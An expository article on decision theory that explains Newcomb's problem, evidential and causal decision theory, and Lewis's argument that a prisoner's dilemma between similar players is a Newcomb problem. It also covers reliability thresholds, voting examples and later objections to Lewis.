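# The prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem: predictors, exploitation and outside observers

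## The prisoner's dilemma, Newcomb's problem and two ways to choose

The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are two puzzles about rational choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people decide separately whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both refuse than if they both cooperate. In Newcomb's problem, one person chooses between two offers after someone else has predicted the choice and set the amounts of money based on that prediction. The prisoner's dilemma comes from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Newcomb's problem comes from decision theory, which studies what a single person has reason to do. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a form of Newcomb's problem when the two people think so much alike that each can guess the other's choice from their own.

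### The prisoner's dilemma

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), he wanted to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists to understand.

Two accomplices sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each of them the same offer. In the version that Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tells, both serve two years if both stay silent and four years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five. Each prisoner cares only about their own sentence. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the accomplice, not the prosecutor) and confessing as defecting.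 Subtracting the years in prison from five gives the payoffs that most writers now use:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| The player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| The player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for temptation (T), reward (R), punishment (P) and the sucker's payoff (S). The basic dilemma arises whenever T > R > P > S.

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting is better either way, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. The dominance principle says that if one option is better whatever the rest of the world is like, a rational person chooses it. The other player faces the same table, so two people who follow the principle get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

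A player who knows only their own payoffs can make the argument, without any view about what the other player wants or whether the other player is rational.

This requires the game to be played only once. When the same two people play repeatedly, cooperating today can cause the other to cooperate tomorrow, and Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, count that as an ordinary effect of the act. In a one-round game, neither player's choice affects the other's.

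### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought up the second puzzle in 1960. According to *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* (2026), he was thinking about the prisoner's dilemma at the time. Benford (2010) recalls that Newcomb never published the puzzle but often talked about it. Martin Kruskal, a mutual friend, told the philosopher Robert Nozick about it at a cocktail party, which Nozick, in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), calls "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick's 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", was the first discussion of the puzzle in print.

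The player faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, but the player cannot see which. The player can take both boxes or only the second, and keeps whatever is inside. A predictor forecast this choice earlier. It put the $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the player would take both. The player knows all of this except what the predictor forecast.

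| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The version Nozick wrote for Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, published in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, adds the rule that the second box stays empty if the predictor expects the player to decide by some random event, so the player can't avoid the problem by tossing a coin.

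In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) spells out some conditions that most writers leave unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Nobody touches the boxes once the predictor has filled them. The player then has plenty of time to think. The order matters because thoughts before the forecast could have influenced it. The player cares only about the money from this one occasion and values each extra dollar equally.

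Nozick asked readers to have "enormous confidence" in the predictor but gave no figure. Schmidtz and Wright supply one, 90 percent. This figure is the reliability q, the probability that the forecast matches the choice, given the choice. The predictor is therefore right about a share q of the people who take one box and the same share of those who take both. Being right 90 percent of the time overall is a weaker condition. If nine people in ten take both boxes, a predictor who always forecasts "both" meets it without ever putting a million in a box.

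By dominance, the player should take both boxes, because the million is either there or not, and in either case taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one. The argument for taking one box relies on the predictor's record of accurate predictions. The predictor has very probably foreseen the player's choice, so a player who takes one box will very probably find the million, while a player who takes both will very probably find only $1,000.

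Schmidtz and Wright show why drawing the table more carefully doesn't settle the matter. If we relabel the columns "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", taking one box pays $1,000,000 in the first column and nothing in the second, while taking both pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second. Neither option now dominates, although the boxes and the money are the same as before.

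So everybody accepts that dominance reasoning needs some rule about which columns are allowed. Suppose a student reasons that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass, and also if she is going to fail, so she goes out for the evening. She has overlooked that studying changes her chance of passing. The columns have to be independent of the choice, and the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that the two main theories of rational choice differ over what kind of independence is required. If it is probabilistic, "the forecast is right" qualifies as a column, since it has probability 0.9 whichever option the player takes, but "the million is in the box" does not. If it is causal, "the million is in the box" qualifies, because nothing the player does now can alter it.

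### Evidential and causal decision theory

Under both theories, a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ in which probabilities they use.

In evidential decision theory the value of an act *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × u(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* runs over the possible states of the world, u(*a*, *s*) is the payoff from doing *a* in state *s*, and P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of the state given that the person does *a*. V measures how good it would be to learn that one was going to do *a*, and the best act is the one with the highest V.

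Causal decision theory comes in several forms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* treats as equivalent in ordinary cases. The simplest to work with is

U(*a*) = Σ P(*k*) × u(*a*, *k*)

where *k* runs over the possible facts that the person cannot influence, including facts about what would cause what. The probabilities no longer depend on the act. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the same contrast in the language of statistics. The evidential quantity compares the people who in fact do one thing with the people who in fact do another. The causal quantity compares what would happen if everyone did the one with what would happen if everyone did the other. Medical researchers know the difference well, since people who take a drug may be healthier than people who don't without the drug having done anything.

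Now take a predictor with q = 0.9. Evidentially:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

For the causal calculation, let *p* be the player's probability that the million is already in the box:

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Both boxes come out exactly $1,000 ahead for every value of *p*. The player doesn't need to know *p*, and q never enters.

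The two theories conflict even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. As many of Gardner's readers worked out, taking one box has the higher evidential value once the predictor's accuracy, q, exceeds 0.5005. The threshold is this low because the prize is a thousand times larger than the guaranteed sum. At q = 0.5 the forecast carries no information, and taking both boxes is best under either theory.

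Nozick defended ignoring a correlation, even one as strong as 0.9, with a story about a man who knows that his father is one of two men. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a taste for scholarship. The son would enjoy an academic career a little more than a career in baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that the son should choose baseball because ballplayers in his position are less likely to carry the gene. Choosing baseball would be evidence that his father was not the man with the disease, but it would not change who his father was.

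Most people agree about the son, but it is less clear whether they must then take both boxes. Nozick himself warned that an easy parallel case cannot settle a hard one, since whatever makes it easy may also be a reason to decide it differently. Schmidtz and Wright think the decision depends on what the player knows about causes. In their view, someone who is certain that the choice has no effect on the box should take both, but someone who cannot rule out an influence has reason to take one, given how much is at stake. That seems sensible advice for a real person, but it doesn't solve the puzzle, because Newcomb's problem is defined so that the choice has no influence.

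### "Why ain't you rich?"

People who take one box ask those who take two why they aren't rich if they're so smart. With q = 0.9, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, and everyone can foresee this. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replies for the causal side that the two-boxers never had a choice about the million. For nearly all of them, the second box was empty before they chose, and taking it alone would have left them with nothing. The predictor, he argues, had reserved the riches for the irrational. The textbook chapter compares air travel, where passengers in business class are richer than passengers in economy, but nobody gets rich by buying the more expensive ticket. On this view, a fair comparison is between two people who face the same boxes, and there the two-boxer is always $1,000 ahead. Lewis did not expect this to convert anyone and called the result a standoff.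 To an evidential theorist, the expectation that a million goes with one of the choices is what makes that choice rational, so a predictor who openly rewards irrationality is a contradiction in terms.

Causal theorists can concede that a person who expects to meet such a predictor next year would do well to become, by then, the kind of person who takes one box. Training oneself in this way can influence the prediction, but the choice itself comes too late to affect it.

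A few writers deny that there is a conflict. David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argue that the story doesn't specify its probabilities, so the two arguments concern different games, one in which the forecast tracks the choice and one in which they are independent. *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* presents this as the solution. Neal objects that if they were independent, the predictor would have no skill, and the predictor's skill is essential to the story. The objection looks right, because a causal theorist accepts the correlation and denies only that it is a reason to give up $1,000. There is still no consensus fifty-seven years after Nozick's paper.

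### Terms, and three questions

The word "exploit" is ambiguous here, because a player can exploit a correlation or another player. The two senses need separate names, and a few other words need fixed meanings.

- Player: the person or program whose choice is under analysis.
- Predictor: whatever forecasts the player's choice and makes the player's payoff depend on the forecast. Another player can fill this role.
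- Observer: a third party who watches, forecasts or knows something about the situation without being one of the players.
- Correlation: a probabilistic link between a player's choice and something the choice does not cause.
- Using the correlation: cooperating because one's own cooperation makes the other's cooperation more probable. Nobody need lose by it; if both players do this, both get 3 instead of 1.
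- Being exploited: losing, in expectation, to a party who profits from knowing how one decides.

The first question is whether a prisoner's dilemma between two similar players is the same problem as Newcomb's, as David Lewis argued in 1979, or only resembles it. The second is who can exploit whom, since a predictor who knows how a player decides may also know which losing offers that player will accept. The third is what an observer changes. A friend who had looked inside the second box would advise taking both boxes, whatever the second contained, and the player can work out that advice without the friend.

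## Rewriting a prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem

By the late 1970s several writers had noticed that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are related, since people argue about dominance in both. Lewis (1979) went further in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. He argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner, and that the two stories differ only in inessential details. He changes these details one at a time until the stories match.

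### The payoffs

Lewis first replaces the prison sentences with money. Two people sit in separate rooms, and each can take $1,000 from a transparent box or decline it. Declining earns a person nothing, but the other person then receives a million dollars in an opaque box.

| | The other player declines | The other player takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| The player declines | R = $1,000,000 | S = $0 |
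| The player takes the thousand | T = $1,001,000 | P = $1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which declining the thousand is cooperating and taking it is defecting. The amounts are the same as in Newcomb's table, where declining the thousand means taking only the opaque box. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner’s Dilemma and Newcomb’s Problem*, points out that the prison sentences can be of any length, and that money can replace prison, provided the players rank the four outcomes in the right order. Lewis suggests that the prison version could also use these amounts if each prisoner faced a long sentence followed by a short one, and escaping the long one cost a million dollars and escaping the short one cost a thousand.

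Neal tells a story with the same payoff table but no prosecutor or boxes. Alice and Sue are embezzling from their employer. The rules stop them from paying themselves, so each has authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. On the morning of the payments, the company changes its policy and lets them pay themselves up to $1,000. Each has one payment to make and must decide alone whether to redirect it to herself. Redirecting it gains her $1,000 and costs the other woman $1,000,000.

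### From the forecast to the other prisoner

Lewis sums up the prisoner's position in three conditions, which in the terms used here are:

- (1) The player can take $1,000 or leave it.
- (2) The player may also receive $1,000,000, but nothing the player does now has any effect on whether that happens.
- (3) The player receives the million if and only if the other player declines the thousand.

Someone standing in front of Newcomb's boxes meets conditions (1) and (2) as well. In place of (3), that person has:

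- (3′) The player receives the million if and only if the predictor forecasts that the player will decline the thousand.

So Lewis has to get from (3′) to (3) without losing anything that makes Newcomb's problem a puzzle.

He starts with the timing of the prediction. Filling the box in advance makes the story more dramatic, but both sides rely on condition (2), and an early forecast is only one good way to secure it. A forecast made at the same moment as the choice would do just as well, and so would a later one that the player could not influence. The word "predict" allows this, since scientists credit a new theory with predicting observations made before it. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether two prisoners decide simultaneously or one after the other.

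Next he removes the forecast itself. Suppose a computer works through data about the player and, if the result comes out one way, sends a pulse of current to a machine that puts the million in the box. Nobody has to read the result or form any belief about the player. There could even be people who fill the box according to the result without realising that it has anything to do with the player's choice. The player's decision is the same in all these cases, so (3′) can give way to something more general:

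- (3″) The player receives the million if and only if a certain process, running before, during or after the choice, has an outcome that would justify a forecast that the player declines.

Lewis calls this a potentially predictive process, and the best example he can think of is simulation. To find out what someone will do, build a replica of that person, put it in a replica of the situation and watch. That gives a special case of (3″):

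- (3‴) The player receives the million if and only if the player's replica declines its thousand.

The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a small working model, a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus. All that matters is how reliably its decision indicates the player's, and even a poor replica may give some indication.

For each prisoner, the easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, namely the other prisoner. If the other prisoner serves as the replica, (3‴) becomes (3), which completes the argument.

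Changing the timing or automating the forecast doesn't affect the player's reasons, but the last substitution, treating a fellow prisoner as a replica, depends on what the player believes about that prisoner. Lewis's critics have mostly attacked this step. Nozick had already described a dilemma between twins, where it is easy to defend the belief that the other prisoner is a replica, but a stranger is a much worse copy. Lewis therefore also needs the predictor's high accuracy to be inessential to Newcomb's problem.

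### How reliable the other player has to be

Let q₁ be the player's probability that the other declines, given that the player declines, and let q₂ be the player's probability that the other takes the thousand, given that the player takes it. These are the values of the reliability q for each move. Lewis calls their mean, (q₁ + q₂)/2, the average estimated reliability. It is "estimated" because q₁ and q₂ are the player's degrees of belief, whatever their source.

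Write M for the value of the million and K for the value of the thousand. The evidential values are

- Declining: q₁ × M
- Taking the thousand: (1 − q₂) × M + K

Declining has the higher value when (q₁ + q₂ − 1) × M > K. With r = K/M, the ratio of the thousand to the million, this becomes q₁ + q₂ > 1 + r, or

(q₁ + q₂)/2 > (1 + r)/2

If value is proportional to money, r is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005, the same figure Gardner's readers found for Newcomb's problem. If a person's first thousand dollars matter more than later ones, r is somewhat larger and the threshold rises a little.

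The threshold is easier to understand as a change in probability. The player's probability of getting the million is q₁ after declining the thousand and 1 − q₂ after taking it, a difference of q₁ + q₂ − 1. Declining costs $1,000, which is what a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million is worth. So the evidential calculation favours declining when the player's choice shifts the probability that the other declines by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

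Suppose a player thinks that a stranger will decline with probability 0.600 if the player declines and 0.598 if the player takes the thousand. Declining then has an expected value of $600,000, and taking the thousand has an expected value of $599,000. Two people whose thinking is almost unrelated can therefore still be alike enough for declining to have the higher expected value. Here q₁ is 0.600 and q₂ is 0.402, so their average is 0.501.

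Neal considers q₁ = 0.2 and q₂ = 0.9, which average 0.55, well above the threshold, even though q₁ is low. Declining the thousand has an expected value of $200,000, compared with $101,000 for taking it, because declining doubles the chance of the million from 10 to 20 percent. But a player who declines gives up a certain $1,000 and has an 80 percent chance of getting nothing. Neal suspects that some people who favour one box in the usual story would hesitate here, and that more of them would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with the same numbers. If that is right, real people may treat the two problems differently even if ideally rational people would not.

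When the average falls below the threshold, the two theories agree that the player should take the thousand. Lewis says this can happen if the players are too different, if both tend to choose at random, or if the thousand is too large relative to the million. He is still willing to call the result a version of Newcomb's problem, since conditions (1), (2) and (3″) hold, though one that nobody would argue about.

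Lewis would take the thousand however alike the players were. He calls taking it "ratting", a pun on "rational". He concludes that the case for taking one box is the same as the case for cooperating with a like-minded partner, and that the case for taking both boxes is the same as the case for defecting. The argument holds whether the players are alike because both are rational or because both are prone to the same irrationality.

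He used the result to answer people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too outlandish to teach anyone about rational choice. If every prisoner's dilemma between sufficiently similar people is a Newcomb problem, they can't dismiss it on that ground, because prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

### Other payoffs

Lewis's payoffs have a special feature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy brings out by writing them with two letters:

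| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| The player cooperates | m | 0 |
| The player defects | m + t | t |

Each player can cooperate, which gives the other player m, or defect, which gains the defector t whatever the other player does. This is a prisoner's dilemma as long as m > t > 0. The 2017 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy added that any prisoner's dilemma can take this form, but the current edition omits the remark. The claim is true if only the ranking of the outcomes matters, but not if the amounts matter, as they do in an evidential calculation. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and no change of units will make those gains equal. In a version with boxes, the contents of the transparent box would also have to depend on the forecast, with 2 in it when the opaque box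 held 3, and 1 when the opaque box was empty.

Taking both boxes would still dominate, so the clash between the two theories survives. Only the threshold needs working out again. For any payoffs,

- V(cooperate) = q₁ × R + (1 − q₁) × S
- V(defect) = (1 − q₂) × T + q₂ × P

Take first the simple case in which both reliabilities equal q. If the moves match, the player gets R by cooperating and P by defecting, so cooperation is ahead by R − P. If they differ, the player gets S by cooperating and T by defecting, so cooperation is behind by T − S. Cooperating has the higher evidential value when q × (R − P) > (1 − q) × (T − S), which is to say when

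q > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

Since T − S is always larger than R − P, the threshold is above one half. How far above depends on how much the players gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Gain from defecting against a cooperator (T − R) | Gain from defecting against a defector (P − S) | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0.5005 |
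| Badici: 0, 1, 9 and 10 years in prison | 1 year | 1 year | 0.556 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.714 |
| 5, 3, 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.833 |

Lewis's remark that the other player need be hardly better than a coin toss at matching the player's move depends on his payoffs of a million and a thousand. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the other player has to match the move more than five times out of seven for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff, which is a lot to expect of a stranger.

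If the two reliabilities differ, the condition for cooperating is

q₁ × (R − S) + q₂ × (T − P) > T − S

The average of q₁ and q₂ determines whether cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the two have the same weight, which requires R − S = T − P. This is equivalent to T − R = P − S, the special feature of Lewis's payoffs. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3q₁ + 4q₂ > 5. The reliability given defection, q₂, counts for more because the other player's cooperation is worth 4 to a defector and only 3 to a cooperator.

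This can change the decision. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₂ is 0.5, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 3.0, so an evidential player defects. If the two figures are swapped, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 1.4, so the same player cooperates. The average is 0.7 in both cases, which is below the 0.714 needed for cooperation when the reliabilities are equal. For these payoffs, a single figure for how alike two players are doesn't settle the decision unless it applies equally to both moves.

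### Starting from Newcomb's problem

Four years before Lewis's paper, the political scientist Steven Brams had connected the puzzles from the other direction. *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (Brams 1975) describes the dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's table lists payoffs only for the player who chooses between the boxes, so a symmetrical version has to give the predictor preferences that mirror the player's. The predictor's best outcome is to leave the opaque box empty for a player who takes only that box, and its worst is to fill the box for a player who takes both. Between these extremes, the predictor would rather be right that the player will take one box than be right that the player will take both. Filling the box then counts as cooperating, and leaving it empty counts as defecting.

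Brams then let both players predict each other's choices, treating one as a leader and the other as a follower, and proposed this as a way out of the dilemma. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), he thought it reasonable to assume that both sides could predict in the superpowers' arms race, since both had intelligence services and reconnaissance satellites.

Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, objects that Brams assumes the probability of a correct prediction. Once the predictor has preferences, that probability should follow from what the two parties want. Weber finds that the assumed probability generally doesn't fit the game's equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither party would gain by changing only their own. In his own model, the predictor wants only to be right, and the player thinks the predictor might be able to change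 the box's contents after seeing the choice. The player takes one box if they put the chance of this at 0.001 or more, which is the thousand divided by the million. The arithmetic resembles Lewis's, but the player has an ordinary causal reason to take one box, since the choice might affect its contents. Lewis's condition (2) rules that out.

Giving the predictor preferences does not always turn Newcomb's problem into a prisoner's dilemma. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argues that only some versions qualify. In those versions, it is an equilibrium for the player to take two boxes and the predictor to predict two, but both would prefer that the player take one box and the predictor predict one.

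Whether a Newcomb problem is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the predictor wants. A predictor who cares only about accuracy, like Weber's, is equally happy with either correct forecast, so only the player is worse off when the correct forecast is two boxes rather than one, and this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. A miser who cares only about paying out as little as possible always does best to leave the opaque box empty, but would rather lose $1,000 to a player who takes both boxes than $1 million to a player who takes one, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma either. But if the miser also values restraint, and would pay more than $999,000 to see the player take only one box, both parties do better with a correct forecast of one box than with a correct forecast of two. Leaving the box empty still saves the miser money whatever the player does, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma.

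Lewis's argument doesn't depend on any of this, because it turns a prisoner's dilemma into a Newcomb problem. The other prisoner has preferences, but the player would face the same choice if an equally reliable machine took that prisoner's place. Preferences are needed only to turn a Newcomb problem into a prisoner's dilemma, because a predictor without preferences then has to become a second player.

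### Voting in a large election

The same substitutions work with more than two people. Neal discusses an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which a citizen decides whether to vote. The puzzle arises only if the citizen is selfish. Someone who cares about others has an ordinary reason to vote even in a huge electorate, because as the number of voters grows, the chance of deciding the result shrinks but the number of people who stand to benefit grows at the same rate.

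In Neal's version, the citizen favours a proposal in a referendum, and it passes if more than half of all eligible voters vote yes. Staying at home saves a little time and trouble, which corresponds to the thousand dollars, and the proposal's passing corresponds to the million. Whether it passes depends on thousands of other people. Those who think like the citizen serve as replicas, so the citizen's decision to vote is evidence that they will vote too.

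Suppose the trouble of voting is equivalent to losing $20 and the proposal is worth $2,000 to the citizen, so the ratio r is 0.01. The $20 loss is the same whether the proposal passes or fails, so T − R equals P − S and Lewis's formula applies, with q₁ as the probability of winning given that the citizen votes and q₂ as the probability of losing given that the citizen stays at home. An evidential voter votes if the average of q₁ and q₂ exceeds 0.505, which means that the probability of winning is more than one percentage point higher given that they vote than given that they stay at home. A causal voter considers only the chance that this one vote will decide the result, finds it negligible and stays at home.

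Condition (2) holds here only approximately, since one vote can decide an election. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the case of 25 supporters who make up the entire electorate. A supporter who knows what the others will do does better to vote if exactly 12 of them will vote, and to stay at home otherwise. Staying at home, the defecting option, therefore doesn't quite dominate. In a national election the exception is too improbable to matter to a selfish voter, but on a small committee it could outweigh every other consideration.

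Neal's second election reverses the evidential advice. The voter is tolerant, which inclines people towards the liberal candidate, and conscientious, which inclines them towards the conservative. On balance this voter prefers the liberal. Conscientious people share a way of deciding whether to vote, so this voter's turning out is evidence that other conscientious people will too, and most of them support the conservative. If the probability of a liberal victory is 0.50 given that the voter abstains and 0.49 given that they vote, the average reliability is 0.495, and an evidential voter stays at home even if voting takes no effort. A causal voter would vote if it took no effort, because of the tiny chance of tipping the result.

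Neal finds the evidential reasoning bizarre here and suspects that it seemed attractive in the referendum only because it agreed with people's moral feelings about voting. An evidential theorist can answer that the formula is the same in both elections and only the facts about who resembles whom differ. But this answer means giving up any general link between evidential reasoning and public spirit, because the voter's replicas are the people who decide in the same way whether to vote, and they may want the other candidate to win.

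## Checking that the rewriting holds

Lewis put the other prisoner in the predictor's place and claimed that this works for every prisoner's dilemma. Whether it works for a particular pair of players depends on what they believe about each other and whether they will meet again, as well as on the payoffs. Several philosophers have objected to Lewis on such grounds. Few of these objections refute him, but most raise something to check before treating a given game as a Newcomb problem.

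### Agreement without a link

Sobel holds that some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems and others are not. His argument dates from 1985, and Badici sets it out in detail. It concerns players who are nearly certain that they will both make the same move:

P(both cooperate or both defect) ≈ 1

Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor requires more than this. Each choice has to be nearly conclusive evidence of the matching forecast, so both reliabilities must be high:

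q₁ ≈ 1 and q₂ ≈ 1

As before, q₁ applies when the player cooperates and q₂ when the player defects.

Twins who think alike meet both conditions. But a player might be 99 percent sure of defecting and, for unrelated reasons, 99 percent sure that the other player will defect. The probability that their moves match is then 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.98. Yet if the player cooperated, the other would still defect with probability 0.99, so q₂ is 0.99 and q₁ is 0.01. These add up to 1, so the player's choice is no evidence about the other's. With Lewis's payoffs, declining the thousand has an expected value of $10,000 and taking it has an expected value of $11,000, so taking it is the better choice under both theories.

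Badici accepts that such cases exist but denies that they count against Lewis. A replica is someone whose reasoning resembles the player's, whereas Sobel's condition requires only that the two decisions match. Lewis was also willing to call a game without a useful link a version of Newcomb's problem, though not one worth arguing about.

This saves the thesis but makes it less useful to Lewis, who wanted to show that real life is full of cases in which the two ideas of rationality conflict. Pairs like Sobel's don't supply any. Anyone who wants to use the rewriting therefore has to estimate q₁ and q₂ separately, including the one for the move the player doesn't expect to make, rather than rely on the belief that both players will probably do the same thing.

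A real link between the players may also be too weak, given the payoffs, to make the theories disagree. In Badici's example, T = $2,100, R = $1,100, P = $1,000 and S = $0, so mutual cooperation is only slightly better than mutual defection. The theories then disagree only if the reliability exceeds 0.9545. Even if two players match each other 90 percent of the time, whichever move they make, defecting is worth more to each of them ($1,110) than cooperating ($990).

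### Whether a strong link removes the dilemma

José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 to the pairs that Sobel accepts. In Badici's account, Bermúdez argues that the other prisoner can act as the predictor only if the players are highly confident that each can serve as a simulation of the other. But players with that confidence regard the two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects as "to all intents and purposes impossible". Bermúdez thinks that people who believe this can't believe that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. They are no longer tempted by T or afraid of S, and only have to choose between 3 each and 1 each.

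Badici rejects the first step, because the other player's decision counts as one of Lewis's potentially predictive processes even if the forecast it justifies is unreliable. According to Badici, the players need only know the rules and that they are both rational people in the same position. That may be enough for a Newcomb problem in the broad sense, but Sobel's example shows that it doesn't guarantee a conflict between the theories.

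A numerical example also counts against Bermúdez's argument. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a reliability of 0.75, the expected payoff is 2.25 for cooperating and 2.00 for defecting, so an evidential player cooperates, while a causal player defects. But a cooperator has a one in four chance of getting nothing, so no one in that position would consider the unequal outcomes impossible.

That leaves pairs whose reliability is close to 1. Here the philosopher Mark Thomas Walker replied that Bermúdez had assumed, without defending it, that the dilemma is harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem. The reply seems fair. A nearly perfect predictor makes the $0 and $1,001,000 cells of Newcomb's table just as improbable, and philosophers have argued about that version for decades. A causal theorist would add that an improbable outcome may still be available. If the other player is going to cooperate,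 this player would get T by defecting, however unlikely it is that the two moves will differ. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) also defends Lewis's original position against Bermúdez.

### Strategic and parametric choice

Bermúdez took up Walker's challenge in 2015 with a different argument. He distinguishes parametric choices, where the environment fixes everything except what the player does, from strategic choices, where what is rational for each player depends partly on what is rational for the others. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard example of strategic choice. Bermúdez denies that Newcomb's problem involves strategic choice, and concludes that any attempt to assimilate the two problems is "doomed from the start".

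Bermúdez argues that the predictor in effect knows what the player will choose, while people playing a game have to choose without such knowledge. Badici replies that even a very reliable forecast is not knowledge. Bermúdez also says that the predictor doesn't really choose, because the player's act determines the forecast. Badici points out that the act doesn't cause the forecast and that the predictor could have made a different one. Badici answers the complaint that the predictor has no preferences among the outcomes by saying that a predictor prefers to be right.

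This last answer is the weakest, since a predictor who wants only to be right doesn't rank the outcomes as a prisoner does. But Lewis needs the prisoner's choice only to resemble the box-chooser's, and it does if only the payoffs and the two reliabilities matter to each of them. Walker, too, argued that the distinction between strategic and parametric choice isn't a reason to reject Lewis. Neal calls Bermúdez's objection merely terminological, because it doesn't affect what his two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, should do, or whether the two theories differ on what they should do.

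A careful prisoner might still hesitate to treat the other as a machine with a known error rate, because the other prisoner is estimating the same two reliabilities at the same time and may change their mind as a result. Lewis takes these reliabilities as given and leaves open how two players could arrive at them.

### One round or many

Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, objects to Lewis's remark that prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life. In the common ones, such as countries deciding whether to put up trade barriers or two competing manufacturers setting prices, the same parties face each other repeatedly. Newcomb's problem also involves a history, since in Nozick's version the predictor has often predicted this player's choices and, as far as the player knows, has never been wrong. Lewis's two prisoners choose once and have no such record to go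 on.

The missing record matters less than it seems to. It affects where the player's estimate of q comes from, but a resemblance between two people can be evidence for q just as a list of past successes can. A long record also doesn't settle what to do. Leslie (1991) imagines someone who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as possible at the last moment, and has found every forecast correct. Even then, the case for opening both boxes can look as strong as ever.

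Future rounds matter much more. Woodward thinks that if the number of rounds is unknown and the predictor does a little better than chance, the player should decline the $1,000 every time. This depends on how the predictor works. If it expects the player to repeat their last move, taking both boxes gains $1,000 this round and costs $1,000,000 the next, so a causal theorist takes one box as long as another round is coming. But if the predictor bases its forecasts on a gene, nothing the player does this round can affect the next forecast. Each round is then a separate Newcomb problem, and the causal theorist takes both boxes every time.

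*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (Schmidt-Petri, 2005) uses repetition to explain why people disagree about whether to take one box or both. Following Lewis, the paper treats taking one box as cooperating, then applies the standard results that players should defect in a single round and cooperate if the rounds continue indefinitely. Nozick's story can be read as a single game or a repeated one, so each camp is right about the version it has in mind. On this account the predictor needs no special powers, because the game is symmetrical and two players who both want to maximise their payoffs will naturally act alike.

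Repetition changes the problem, however, because today's choice can influence whether the player gets the million in later rounds, which Lewis's condition (2) rules out. The argument therefore doesn't support one-boxing in a single round, which is what most one-boxers defend.

The explanation of the predictor's accuracy has a similar gap, because the two parties' moves can match without being linked. If both defect because defecting dominates, their moves will certainly match, but a player who cooperated would be cooperating alone.

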